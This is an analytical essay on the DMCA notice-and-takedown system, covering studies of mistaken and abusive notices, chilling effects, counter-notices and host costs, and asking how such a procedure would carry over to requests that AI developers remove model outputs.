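# Notice and Takedown as a Template for Removing AI Model Behaviors on Request

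## How notice and takedown works, and what changes when the target is a model

Notice and takedown is a legal procedure for getting unlawful material off the internet. A person who objects to something online writes to the company that stores it (the host), which either removes the material or risks liability for it. The best-known version is section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which the US Congress passed in 1998 to handle copyright complaints. Copyright owners feared that easy digital copying would lead to massive infringement, and internet companies feared lawsuits over what their users posted. Section 512 gives hosts a "safe harbor", or protection from liability, if they meet stated conditions. A central condition is that they act quickly on complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this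 exchange a "grand bargain" between the two industries.

People now bring similar complaints to the companies that train AI models. A novelist wants a chatbot to stop reproducing her book, and someone else wants it to stop producing the claim that he went to prison. Under a takedown system for models, they could send the developer a removal request, and the developer would have to stop the output or face liability. How well the old procedure would carry over to models depends on what each of its steps requires.

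### One complaint under section 512(c)

Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a stranger's page, on a site that stores users' uploads. Section 512(c), in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, covers this case. The host must already have named an agent to receive complaints and given the agent's details to the Copyright Office.

The photographer sends that agent a written notice. She must sign it, name the photograph, give her contact details, and identify the copy she wants removed with enough information for the host to find it. She must also state that the notice is accurate and that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. Only her statement that she has authority to act for the copyright owner is made under penalty of perjury. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the owner of a US work needs a registration to sue but not to send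 a notice.

The host must then "expeditiously" remove the picture or disable access to it, even though nobody has yet ruled on the photographer's claim. The statute doesn't specify a number of hours, but the Copyright Office advises that larger services will generally have to move faster than small ones. The host must also promptly tell the uploader what it has done.

The uploader can let the matter drop or send a counter-notice, a formal reply asking for the picture back. In it he states, under penalty of perjury, that he believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification, whereas the photographer swore only to her authority. He also gives his name, address and telephone number and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and restores the picture 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless she first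 reports that she has sued. A baseless notice can therefore keep lawful material offline for at least two weeks, even when the uploader replies the same day.

Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly and materially misrepresents that material is infringing, or that a host removed it by mistake, owes damages and legal fees to the people injured by the misrepresentation. Honest mistakes are not penalized. Section 512(i) requires the host to have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", so repeated notices can lead a host to close a user's account. Under section 512(m), the host has no duty to monitor its service, so if another user posts the same photograph, the photographer has to find it and send another notice.

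The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study* put the volume of takedown notices at over a million a day. In 2020 the Office concluded that the system had become "unbalanced", but it recommended adjustments rather than wholesale change.

### The host's decision

Compliance is voluntary. A host that ignores a notice loses the safe harbor for that material, but under section 512(l) it keeps every other defense it had. So the host has a real choice, and a simple formula captures most of it. Let *p* be the chance that the host ends up liable if it leaves the file up (the chance that the complainant sues, times the chance that she wins). Let *D* be the damages and *V* what the file is worth to the host. The host removes the file when

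*p* × *D* > *V*.

This calculation leaves out the file's value to the uploader and the public, in large part because of Section 512(g)(1). That section shields the host from claims over a good-faith removal, even if the material is lawful, provided the host follows the counter-notice steps. A host that wrongly removes a file therefore loses *V* and little else.

A host decides separately whether to review a notice before acting on it. Suppose a review costs *c* and a share *m* of notices are mistaken. A host that removes everything without review loses *V* on each mistaken notice, so reviewing can save it at most *m* × *V* per notice on average. It reviews only if *c* is less than *m* × *V*.

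US copyright law makes *D* large. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) puts statutory damages, which a winning plaintiff can claim instead of proving an actual loss, at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is willful. Suppose a file will earn the host $5 over its lifetime, and the host thinks it 99% likely that it would never have to pay anything.

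| Damages for one work | Expected cost of keeping the file, at a 1% chance of liability | Chance of liability above which removal is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $7.50 | 1 in 150 |
| $30,000 | $300 | 1 in 6,000 |
| $150,000 | $1,500 | 1 in 30,000 |

The host removes the file in every row, and legal fees would only make keeping it more expensive. Reviewing each notice first doesn't change that. Ten minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour costs $5. If three notices in ten were mistaken (an invented figure), review would save the host at most $1.50 a notice, because the file is worth only $5 to it. The employee would also have to be confident that the chance of a $30,000 liability was below 1 in 6,000 for the file to be worth keeping. If the file were worth $2,000 to the host, say because it belonged to a big customer, it would be worth defending even at a 1% risk of paying $30,000.

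These figures describe the incentives hosts face and don't predict what each host will do. Some care about their reputation with users, and some fight bad notices on principle. But the incentive is to remove first, and section 512(g)(4) strengthens it by protecting a host from copyright liability for restoring material after a proper counter-notice. The cheapest course is to remove material at once and restore it only if the uploader objects, so correcting errors depends almost entirely on the uploader.

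### What *Cox v. Sony* did to the incentive

The formula matters only if *p* is more than negligible, and the U.S. Supreme Court reduced *p* in March 2026 with *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing music, and Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded $1 billion, or a little under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

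All nine justices voted to reverse. The majority held that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose, and that a plaintiff can show intent only by proving that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. The record companies objected that this would leave the DMCA safe harbor without a purpose. The majority replied that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses" and imposes no liability of its own. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, wrote that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence".

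For access providers she may well be right. The law professor Tyler Ochoa argues in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that hosts are in a different position, since Cox stored nothing and so had nothing to take down. A host can still face direct liability for its own copying or display of the work, and vicarious liability for profiting from infringement it could have controlled. Neither requires knowledge or intent, and the safe harbor covers both, so Ochoa expects hosts to keep their takedown procedures. Mass Law Blog sees a much bigger change. It argues that a provider that ignores notices now faces no contributory liability unless it actively promotes infringement, and that this alters the calculation for the entire DMCA regime. The two disagree less about contributory liability than about how much threat the other doctrines still pose.

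Early rulings since *Cox* conflict. Six days after the decision, a federal judge in California let a photographer's claims against Twitter go ahead, on the allegation that Twitter had ignored takedown notices for 111 pictures, though the three-year time limit for suing ruled out 38 of them. The judge treated the failure to act as Twitter's own infringement, an approach that avoids *Cox*. *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, calls that reasoning wrong and notes that another California court rejected a similar argument against YouTube in June. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reads the Twitter ruling as a sign that failing to act on a specific notice remains risky, at least at the start of a case. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told senators in May that *Cox* had "altered the incentives"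 for online services and that Congress might want to respond, according to Complete Music Update's *This may be the “moment” to rewrite copyright law* (2026).

Suppose *Cox* cut the host's risk tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. The expected cost of keeping the $5 file would then be 75 cents if $750 were at stake, so the host would keep it, but $30 if $30,000 were at stake, so the host would remove it. Hosts therefore seem to have a weaker incentive to remove files, though still enough to remove low-value ones when the possible damages are high.

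AI companies have begun to invoke the decision. The image generator company Midjourney relies on it to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that *Cox* still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement. In May 2026 a judge let authors pursue the chipmaker NVIDIA over scripts that, they allege, served only to fetch and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit treats that as an example of the "tailored" service that *Cox* left exposed. The Congressional Research Service expects that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what users do. But *Cox* limits liability for other people's acts. It would be little help to an AI company if a court decided that the company itself made the copy when its model reproduced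 a chapter of a novel. The decision also doesn't cover complaints unrelated to copyright.

### Where a developer can change a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. In training, software runs enormous amounts of text or images through the model and adjusts the weights until its output resembles the data. The finished model doesn't look things up in that data, but it can sometimes reproduce parts of it closely, which researchers call memorization. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, warn against taking the word in its human sense, because training handles the passages that end up memorized no differently from the rest, so the developer has no list of them.

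A developer who wants to stop an output can remove the offending documents from the training data and train the model again, which is very expensive for a large model. It can also change the finished model's weights through further training. One version of this, machine unlearning, aims to make the model act as if it had never learned certain data or abilities. A cheaper option is to change the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's question. The developer can also leave the model alone and add an output filter, which is separate software that checks each answer and blocks whatever matches a rule. None of these is as clean as deleting a file. Instructions and filters are also part of the service around the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can run it without them.

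Which of these makes sense depends on the complaint. A copied text is closest to what the DMCA handles, because there is an original to compare with the output and a filter can search for matching strings. String matching won't catch imitation of an author's style, which Cooper and colleagues place outside memorization. A false claim about a person has no original to match, the model can word it in any number of ways, and settling whether it is false may take a trial. Someone who objects to a likeness, such as a realistic image of their face, often has no copyright to invoke. The U.S. Copyright Office says people who appear in a photograph can use section 512 only if they own the copyright, which usually means that they took the picture. A dangerous ability, such as giving practical help with a biological weapon, has no owner, so any member of the public might ask for its removal, and the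 developer would have to weigh a risk instead of checking a claim of ownership.

### No address, no uploader, no finished output

A section 512(c) notice must give the location of the material, usually as a web address. Mass Law Blog's *A Postscript to my AI Series* (2024) identifies this as the obstacle to using the procedure against AI companies, since copyright owners cannot locate or identify their work inside a model. A complainant can submit a prompt and the answer it produced, but that is evidence of a behavior and doesn't show where the work is in the model. The prompt can't serve as an address either, because a reworded version may produce the same passage and the same prompt may later produce something else.

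So someone has to decide how wide a class of outputs the request covers. If the developer defines the class too narrowly, the model can still produce the passage under another prompt, but a broad definition also blocks lawful answers. In the host's formula, *V* was the value of one file, and here it is the value to the developer of all the outputs in the class. For a private person's name that is close to nothing, so the developer loses little by blocking broadly. The developer has more reason to resist when the request covers a subject like virology, where *V* is large.

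The lack of an uploader may matter more. Under section 512, a particular person learns of the removal, has a stake in the material and can demand it back. When a developer blocks a kind of answer, the loss falls on future users who would have asked for it, and they aren't told. The developer could contest a bad request itself, but it has the same financial incentive to comply as the host with the $5 file. Section 512(f) would also lose much of its force, since there is no uploader who might sue over a false notice.

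A DMCA notice concerns material a host already stores. The host deletes it, anyone can check that it is gone, and the host has no duty to watch for the next copy. A request to remove a model behavior concerns outputs that don't exist yet. If the developer uses a filter, it has to check every future output, which is monitoring that section 512(m) doesn't require of hosts. If it changes the model's weights instead, it has to show that no prompt will bring the output back, and a finite number of tests can't establish that. Fair use, the US exception for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting, is also harder to judge because it depends partly on what the copy is for. One can look at the page where a file is hosted and judge its use, but future outputs have no use to examine yet. A block on the passage applies equally to a reader who wants a free copy of the book and a student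 who wants to quote two lines.

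## Wrong and abusive takedowns under the DMCA

Since hosts have little reason to check notices, the system's accuracy depends mostly on the people who send them. Few hosts publish their notices, so outsiders have had trouble judging how careful senders are. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, therefore used Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive.

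### Checking notices by hand

The researchers took all 288,675 notices that Lumen held from May to October 2013. One notice can list hundreds of web addresses, so these contained more than 108 million requests. They drew 1,826 requests at random and, with a team of law students, compared the work each sender claimed to be protecting with the page the sender wanted removed.

Nearly all the requests were to remove links from Google's web search rather than to delete files. Agents acting for copyright owners sent 92% of the requests, apparently by automated means. More than two-thirds concerned torrent and file search sites, which people often use for piracy.

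In 4.2% of the requests, the sender had picked the wrong material. An agent for the television company HBO, protecting the series *Girls*, complained about an episode of *New Girl*. The British record industry's trade association, looking for songs by the singer Usher, reported a film called *The House of Usher*. Over the six months, 4.2% would be about 4.5 million requests. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, but they used a margin of error that fits a share near 50%. For a share this small, a random sample of 1,826 gives a range of roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million.

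A much larger group, 28.4%, raised clear questions about validity. Of all requests, 15.4% seemed to fall short of the statute's requirements. In most of these, the address led to a page listing many different works, or the sender hadn't identified its own work. Another 7.3% had features that favor a fair use defense, and many of those concerned remixes or cover versions. In 2.3%, the complaint seemed to concern something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

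"Questionable" is weaker than "wrong". A request with a vague address may still concern a pirated film, and the reviewers didn't have enough information for a full fair use analysis. But they gave senders the benefit of the doubt in the 26% of cases where the material had disappeared before they could look at it, counting those requests as valid unless they found another problem.

About 95% of the requests came from members of a Google program for high-volume senders with a record of accurate notices. Yet one large agent, MarkMonitor, sent more than 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had closed the year before. Those requests probably did no harm, but they suggest that no one was checking whether the sites still existed.

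Google reported an overall removal rate of 97.5%. If that rate held for these requests, Google granted about nine in ten of the questionable ones even if every request it refused was questionable. If every request it refused was an outright mismatch, it still granted about 1.8 million mismatches.

### Image search and one persistent sender

For their second sample, Urban and colleagues took 1,732 requests sent to Google Image Search, where they expected different senders. Most of the senders were individuals and small businesses acting for themselves, and 70.2% of the requests raised serious questions about validity.

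One person, whom the researchers give the pseudonym Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the requests in the sample. She was in a dispute in Sweden over modeling photographs of herself, and most of her requests concerned forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or harassing. She may have had a real grievance, but none of her requests was a proper copyright complaint. She sent nearly a million requests in six months across all of Google's services in the archive, though she labeled most of them as other legal complaints, not DMCA notices.

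Without Miller, the questionable share of the image sample falls to 36.8%, which is still higher than in the main sample.

| | Main sample (almost all web search) | Image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by an agent for the copyright owner | 91.8% | 1.1% |
| Raised questions about validity | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Doubtful under the statute's requirements for a notice | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
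| Subject matter doubtful for a copyright notice | 2.3% | 15.1% |

Notices from automated systems often didn't make clear what the complaint was about. Individuals usually identified the picture well enough, but many had no good copyright claim to it. Some wanted a photograph of themselves removed for privacy reasons. Others were businesses objecting to a competitor's use of a product photo. More than half of the possible fair uses were on news sites.

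Google was more selective here and removed 58.8% of the links. This is some evidence that a company can catch bad notices when it receives tens of thousands rather than a hundred million, but Google still missed many. Only about 30% of the requests raised no questions, so if the same removal rate applied to the sample, at least 49% of the links it removed came from questionable requests.

The image sample is probably the better guide to requests about AI models. A private person who wants a chatbot to stop repeating an accusation has more in common with Miller, or with someone who dislikes a photograph, than with a film studio's agent. A developer would also find such a complaint harder to check than a claim that a file contains a particular film.

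### Notices that researchers knew to be false

Some researchers have tested hosts by sending them notices the researchers knew were invalid. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society has collected several of these tests. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers in the Netherlands and posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay, long out of copyright. It then complained of infringement using different contact details. Seven of the ten providers removed the essay.

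In a similar test, researchers at Oxford posted a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) through one British and one American provider, then complained to both. The British company removed it without question. The American company replied that the complainant would first have to meet the DMCA's formal requirements, including a statement of good-faith belief and another under penalty of perjury.

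The contrast suggests that requiring sworn statements helps. Anyone who lies takes a legal risk, and the host has a reason to wait that doesn't depend on judging the claim. But the comparison covers only one company in each country, and the two may have differed in other ways.

Every request in the web-search sample came through a Google form that requires the DMCA's statements, and very few had problems with those formalities. Senders still named the wrong material in one request out of 25. An automated system can fill in a declaration as easily as a name, and the perjury clause covers only the sender's authority to act for the owner. A similar form for models would probably deter pranksters, but it wouldn't make a careless company more accurate or stop someone willing to lie.

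In India, Rishabh Dara sent a range of online companies increasingly unreasonable takedown requests and recorded their responses. Some removed material on plainly invalid legal grounds, and some removed material that Dara hadn't complained about. The second mistake would be easier to make with a model, because the developer has to decide which outputs a request covers.

These tests are small, and those with known dates are old, so we can't use them to estimate how often hosts obey bad notices today. But they show that the incentive to remove first has led companies to remove lawful text, even when a quick search could have confirmed that it was lawful.

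### Rivals, reputations and fake claims

People learned early on that they could use copyright notices for purposes other than protecting copyright. In 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter studied notices about Google's services from the DMCA's first years. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 55% involved disputes between competitors, and 31% presented significant questions about the copyright claim. A competitor's complaint may be valid, since shops do copy each other's pictures. But a business that can remove a rival's page from search results for two weeks benefits even if its claim has no merit.

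Protecting a reputation is another motive for misusing takedown requests. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren (2018) examined requests to Google about 9,890 web addresses on Israel's .il domain. About two-thirds concerned damage to someone's reputation rather than copyright, and a single abusive sender was behind most of those. Of the actual copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement, and only 5% identified uses that were probably lawful. So a takedown system can work well for the complaints it exists to handle and still attract many others. The Israeli sender and Ella Miller each supplied more bad requests than everyone else in their datasets put together, which is possible only because sending an extra notice takes almost no money or effort.

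In March 2026 someone used the same method against an investigation by Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism. The investigation was about Clickout Media, a marketing company that buys established websites to exploit their Google rankings. The anonymous complainant alleged that Press Gazette had copied a 2024 article on the technology site The Verge. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages*, the two articles were unrelated, but Google delisted the investigation.

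In June, an entity calling itself DRF Corp sent a second notice, accusing Press Gazette of copying its content "word for word" (Ponsford, 2026, *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*). The notice cited a deleted Reddit post about online casinos as the original, but the article removed from Google search was about error-strewn football stories published under the names of AI-generated reporters.

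Google restored both articles after a few days. It never told Press Gazette about either removal, and the editors found out from search specialists who were following the story. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, counts more than 10,000 requests under DRF's name. Nobody has established publicly who was behind the two notices.

Other publishers have waited longer. The Helsinki Times (2026) says that false notices kept its pages and those of affiliated sites out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue. Press Gazette could make its case in public and, at least the first time, get a quick answer from Google, which most websites can't do.

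In a 2025 case unrelated to copyright, a bug in Google's public tool for removing web addresses from search let anonymous attackers hide pages that were still online, according to Search Engine Journal. More than 400 articles from one site disappeared from search results. Any channel that removes things on request will attract this kind of abuse if its checks are weak, including a channel for changing AI models.

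AI has also made claims easier to produce. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, describes how Samantha Shokin recorded a 50-second version of a Bulgarian folk song during the pandemic. The song is in the public domain and the recording was her own. In October 2026 YouTube removed her video after a complaint from Media Nov Records, a company that runs about 500 channels of mostly AI-generated material. Media Nov advertises automated takedowns and AI that recognizes its clients' music across platforms.

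Shokin sent two counter-notices. YouTube rejected both, saying it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov. Neither company gave her a person to talk to. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), Media Nov dropped its claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. Its explanation was that the video had no views, but the video had 125,000.

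### Why section 512(f) rarely deters

The people behind these notices risk a lawsuit under section 512(f), but only if they knew their claim was false. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, have made this knowledge hard to prove.

In *Rossi v. MPAA* (2004), the film industry's trade association had used the DMCA to shut down a website it accused of offering pirated films. *Safe Harbors Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (Scott, 2012) points out that a brief investigation would have revealed that the site contained no such material. The court still ruled for the association, because the sender of a takedown notice needs only a sincere belief that the material infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable.

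In 2007 Stephanie Lenz put a 29-second home video of her toddler dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy" on YouTube, and Universal Music had it taken down. Lenz got it back with a counter-notice and sued under section 512(f). In *Lenz v. Universal*, she argued that the clip was obviously fair use and that Universal had never considered whether it was.

The Ninth Circuit agreed with Lenz that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But the court added that if the owner considers fair use and sincerely concludes that it doesn't apply, judges won't overrule that belief, even if they disagree with it. A sender can therefore meet the duty even if its analysis is brief and its conclusion wrong. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after Lenz posted the video.

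This leaves careless senders fairly safe. A company whose software confuses *Girls* with *New Girl* has made a false statement without knowing it was false. Section 512(f) does cover deliberate lies like the ones about Press Gazette, but the problem then is finding the liar, who may have used an invented name and may live abroad.

Even a sender with a known address runs little risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing a section 512(f) case would cost $50,000, that one target in 200 sues, and that one suit in five succeeds. The expected penalty is $50 per false notice, which a company might willingly pay to hide a damaging article for two weeks.

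Hosts told Urban and colleagues in interviews that senders feel no pressure to check their requests because they face no effective liability for bad ones. The Recording Industry Association of America objected to forms that warn senders about liability for misrepresentation, arguing that the warning might discourage claimants.

### The case for copyright owners

Copyright owners have the opposite complaint, that the system leaves too much infringing material up. In 2020 the Copyright Office reported that section 512 had become unbalanced, to the disadvantage of copyright owners. Much of its criticism concerned the courts, which in its view had been too lenient about how hosts treat repeat infringers and how much a host must know before it has to act without a notice. On false notices, it suggested only that Congress monitor the effects of *Lenz*.

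Copyright owners' main practical complaint is that removed files come back. They have to send a new notice each time, which is a large part of why there are so many automated notices. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress that she spent "countless hours" trying to get her music taken down, mostly without success. Uploaders can also send counter-notices in bad faith, and the owner must then sue to keep the material down.

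Two critiques respond directly to the research. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline note that the 4.2% of outright mismatches amounts to about 77 requests in the sample. They say most of the "questionable" requests could well be valid, since remixes and cover versions aren't automatically fair use. They also argue that the study can't support changes to the rules for sites that host users' material, because 99.8% of the requests went to Google's web search.

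Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* adds that the study's researchers grouped clerical errors with abuse and interviewed neither small senders of takedown notices nor the people whose material was removed. It also objects that Google helped fund the study and that notices from one woman in Sweden dominate the image sample.

Some of this is right. The 28.4% figure is not a rate of abuse, although news coverage sometimes treated it as a rate of bad notices. Urban and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their data to all takedown notices. They disclosed Google's funding and say neither Google nor their other funder directed the work or saw the results before publication.

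They reply to the small percentages that each mistake can affect somebody's speech, so millions of mistakes matter however many other notices are correct. That is true, but the harm varies a great deal. Wrongly removing a link to a torrent site's search results does the public almost no harm, whereas a newspaper loses readers every day that its reporting is missing from Google. Neither side has measured the harm, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the error rate is tolerable.

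Both critiques also cite Google's removal rate of about 97% as a sign that the notices were mostly sound. This is weak evidence, because the rate would be just as high if Google approved nearly everything without looking closely, as the tests in the Netherlands and Britain show some companies have done. The rate does show that Google could usually act on the addresses it received, so the vague ones were less of a practical problem than the study implies.

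The researchers reported the results with and without Miller, which was better than drawing another sample. Nova Southeastern University suggests that they should have noticed the sample was bad and replaced it, but Miller would have dominated the next one too. She sent 53% of the requests in a random sample, which means that she sent about half of all the image-search requests.

The objection about web search is the strongest one for hosting sites, but it matters less for AI models. A search engine has no account relationship with the owner of a page it delists, and the DMCA doesn't require it to notify them. Press Gazette therefore learned of its removals from strangers. A developer that blocks an answer similarly has no uploader to notify.

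## Silenced users and costs for small hosts under the DMCA

Unlike a search engine, a host that stores uploads has to tell the uploader when it removes something. Some of these uploaders did nothing wrong, and the news may make them wary of posting anything else. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech because they fear a complaint or a penalty.

### What people post after a notice

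*Privacy and Legal Automation* (Penney, 2019) combined a review of 1,000 blogs and Twitter accounts that had received DMCA notices with a survey of 1,296 people, who were asked to imagine that a complaint like a DMCA notice had taken down something they had posted. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 72% said they would be less likely to share things they had made themselves.

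*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) gives the same percentages for 1,212 questionnaires from March 2014, so both articles probably draw on the same survey. The 2019 abstract calls the sample nationally representative, but according to the 2017 article, respondents were volunteers from a crowdsourcing site who were younger than US internet users in general and had slightly lower incomes.

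The 2017 article also compares the legal notice with other threats. In its survey, 62% of respondents said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak about certain topics, and 39% said the same of a vague law against cyberbullying. These differences are more trustworthy than the 75% itself, because someone who exaggerates their own caution probably does so in every scenario. If a friend posted about receiving a legal notice, 76% said they would be more careful about what they said online.

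Women were more likely than men to say that a takedown notice would quiet them, and less likely to say they would contest a wrong one. The Stanford Center calls the difference in willingness to contest meaningful, but it appears small in Penney's own statistics, at roughly six percentage points.

A survey like this can show how people expect to react and which threats worry them most, but not whether they would really silence themselves, because the respondents had nothing at stake. We need to observe people who received real notices to find that out.

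*Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2023) compared the activity of 9,818 Twitter accounts before and after each received a takedown notice, using about 5.2 million tweets. On average, daily posting had been rising slightly before the notice and declined slightly each day after it. The Stanford Center puts the overall drop at 3.2%.

The drop is real, but the notices may not have caused all of it. People are more likely to attract a complaint when they are posting more than usual, and their posting would tend to return to normal anyway. That alone could produce a rise before the notice and a fall after it. Twitter may also have suspended some of the accounts. Penney, who also worked on this study, told Lumen that the notices dated from January and February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted people's habits.

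A comparison group would help separate these explanations. In *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, Magesan, Morales and Muço studied a 2020 Turkish law on social media by comparing the law's public critics with celebrities and others it was unlikely to affect. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) announced a follow-up with matched accounts in a preliminary version of the Twitter study, but the 2023 abstract still describes only the before-and-after comparison.

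The study also did not analyze what the missing tweets would have contained. If people simply stopped posting pirated clips, the notices worked as intended.

The 75% and the 3.2% are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of posts. Someone can avoid a single risky topic while tweeting almost as much as before. Together, the figures make some chilling effect likely, though the amount of lawful speech lost could be small.

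A removal request to an AI developer probably wouldn't frighten users in this way, because a user whose question the model refuses hasn't received a legal threat.

### Why few people contest a removal

Only 34% of Penney's respondents said they would challenge a notice they believed was mistaken, while 36% said they wouldn't and 30% didn't know. Among the latter two groups, 81% mentioned the cost of a legal challenge, 66% the time, and 53% a wish to avoid trouble. Yet richer respondents were no more willing to challenge a notice than poorer ones. Familiarity with internet law made more difference, and many people have none. Copyright Evidence's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021)* summarizes a survey of people who make fan fiction and other fan works. About 75% of them didn't know the DMCA, and those who did couldn't describe it properly.

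Real counter-notices seem to be much rarer than the 34% suggests. Many of the services that Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed had never received one, according to the World Intermediary Liability Map's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016). IPWatchdog (2016) objects that the study has no hard data on how often people use counter-notices or how well they work. It adds that the absence of counter-notices from the Google samples means little, since a search engine has no uploader to alert.

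The objection about Google is right. The absence of counter-notices at a small host doesn't prove much either. If 1% of removals led to a counter-notice, a service with 50 notices a year would expect one every two years. But Automattic (2017), the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com, has both uploaders and plenty of notices, and it called the number of counter-notices "remarkably low". It thought users feared an expensive lawsuit even where they would win. It didn't attribute the low number to accurate notices, more than a third of which lacked required information or got it wrong.

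Users have reason not to file a counter-notice, because a complainant who wants the material to stay down then has to sue. Suppose a blogger values a post at $200 and sees a 1% chance of a suit that would cost $30,000 to defend. The expected cost of the counter-notice is $300, so the blogger gives up the post even if it is lawful. The host makes the same calculation, but with a safe harbor that the blogger lacks.

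A counter-notice includes contact details, so an anonymous critic who files one against a company would have to tell the company who they are and where they live. Some complainants may value that information more than the takedown.

Users who send a counter-notice also wait 10 to 14 business days for their material to be restored, which can outlast their reason for posting it. Seltzer describes how John McCain's presidential campaign complained to YouTube about this delay in a letter dated October 13, 2008, after the site had removed some of the campaign's videos. Had the campaign sent a counter-notice that day, YouTube would have restored the videos between October 27 and October 31, for an election on November 4. The campaign asked YouTube to review notices against candidates' videos before acting on them, but other users would still have had to wait.

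Some people who do object to a takedown get no reply. A writer for the Columbia Journalism Review sent Twitter a counter-notice after the television company Starz had a tweet removed, and heard nothing back. The next day Starz told *Variety* that a contractor had gone too far. The contractor had taken down more than 20 tweets over a weekend.

People seem more willing to object when doing so is less of a burden. In 2020 the French Ministry of Culture published a representative survey of internet users over 15, which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society cites from a summary by the advocacy group Communia. A third of users had shared other people's audio or video on a platform, and 13% of those had had an upload blocked. Of that 13%, 58% had challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of the challenges succeeded.

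About a third of the people with a blocked upload (56% of 58%) got the latest one back. Communia puts this at more than 700,000 people, or 1.4% of French internet users. The 56% isn't an error rate for all blocking, because people with a good case are more likely to complain and some uploads may have come back because the copyright owner never answered. But the survey doesn't fit well with the idea that people stay silent mainly because they know they are in the wrong. Most of these users probably filled in a platform's own form, which needn't require them to accept a US court's jurisdiction.

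### How the number of notices changes the work

The same procedure costs some hosts almost nothing and others a great deal. For their first study, Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and six large senders of notices, promising confidentiality to nearly all of them. Fifteen of the services had fewer than 100 employees. The researchers sorted the services into three groups:

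| Group | Notices received | Usual handling |
|---|---|---|
| DMCA Classic | Dozens or hundreds a year | Employees read each notice |
| DMCA Auto | Tens of thousands to millions a year | Software processes most notices, and employees look at a few |
| DMCA Plus | Often very many, or the service fears that they will come | The service adds measures the law doesn't require, such as filtering uploads or letting trusted senders remove files themselves |

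Most of the 29 were Classic, and nine received fewer than 100 notices in 2013. The host's formula predicted that a host wouldn't review notices about low-value files, but these services do because they receive so few. Some reject most of them. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, refused 76% of its 21 requests, and Reddit refused 62% of its 176. But most Classic services said they removed material when they weren't sure, and the World Intermediary Liability Map notes that those that fought abuse usually did so for cultural rather than commercial reasons.

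A service can leave this group quickly. One respondent received fewer than ten notices a month in about 2009 and more than a million removal requests a month by the time of the study. If each review takes ten minutes and costs $5, ten reviews cost $50 a month, while a million would cost $5 million and require about a thousand full-time reviewers. No company does that for files worth a few dollars, so a service with that many requests buys or builds software to process them.

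The software then makes it easier to send more notices. Copyright owners automate their searches, hosts automate their handling of notices in response, and Urban and colleagues describe each as encouraging the other. Google received 4,275 notices in 2009 and 441,370 in 2012, and the 2012 notices contained more than 54 million requests. Senders told the researchers that they spot-check the results but accept some mistakes as a consequence of enforcement on this scale. At one service, senior staff met every two weeks to review doubtful cases and decide whether to "bet the company" by leaving wrongly targeted material online.

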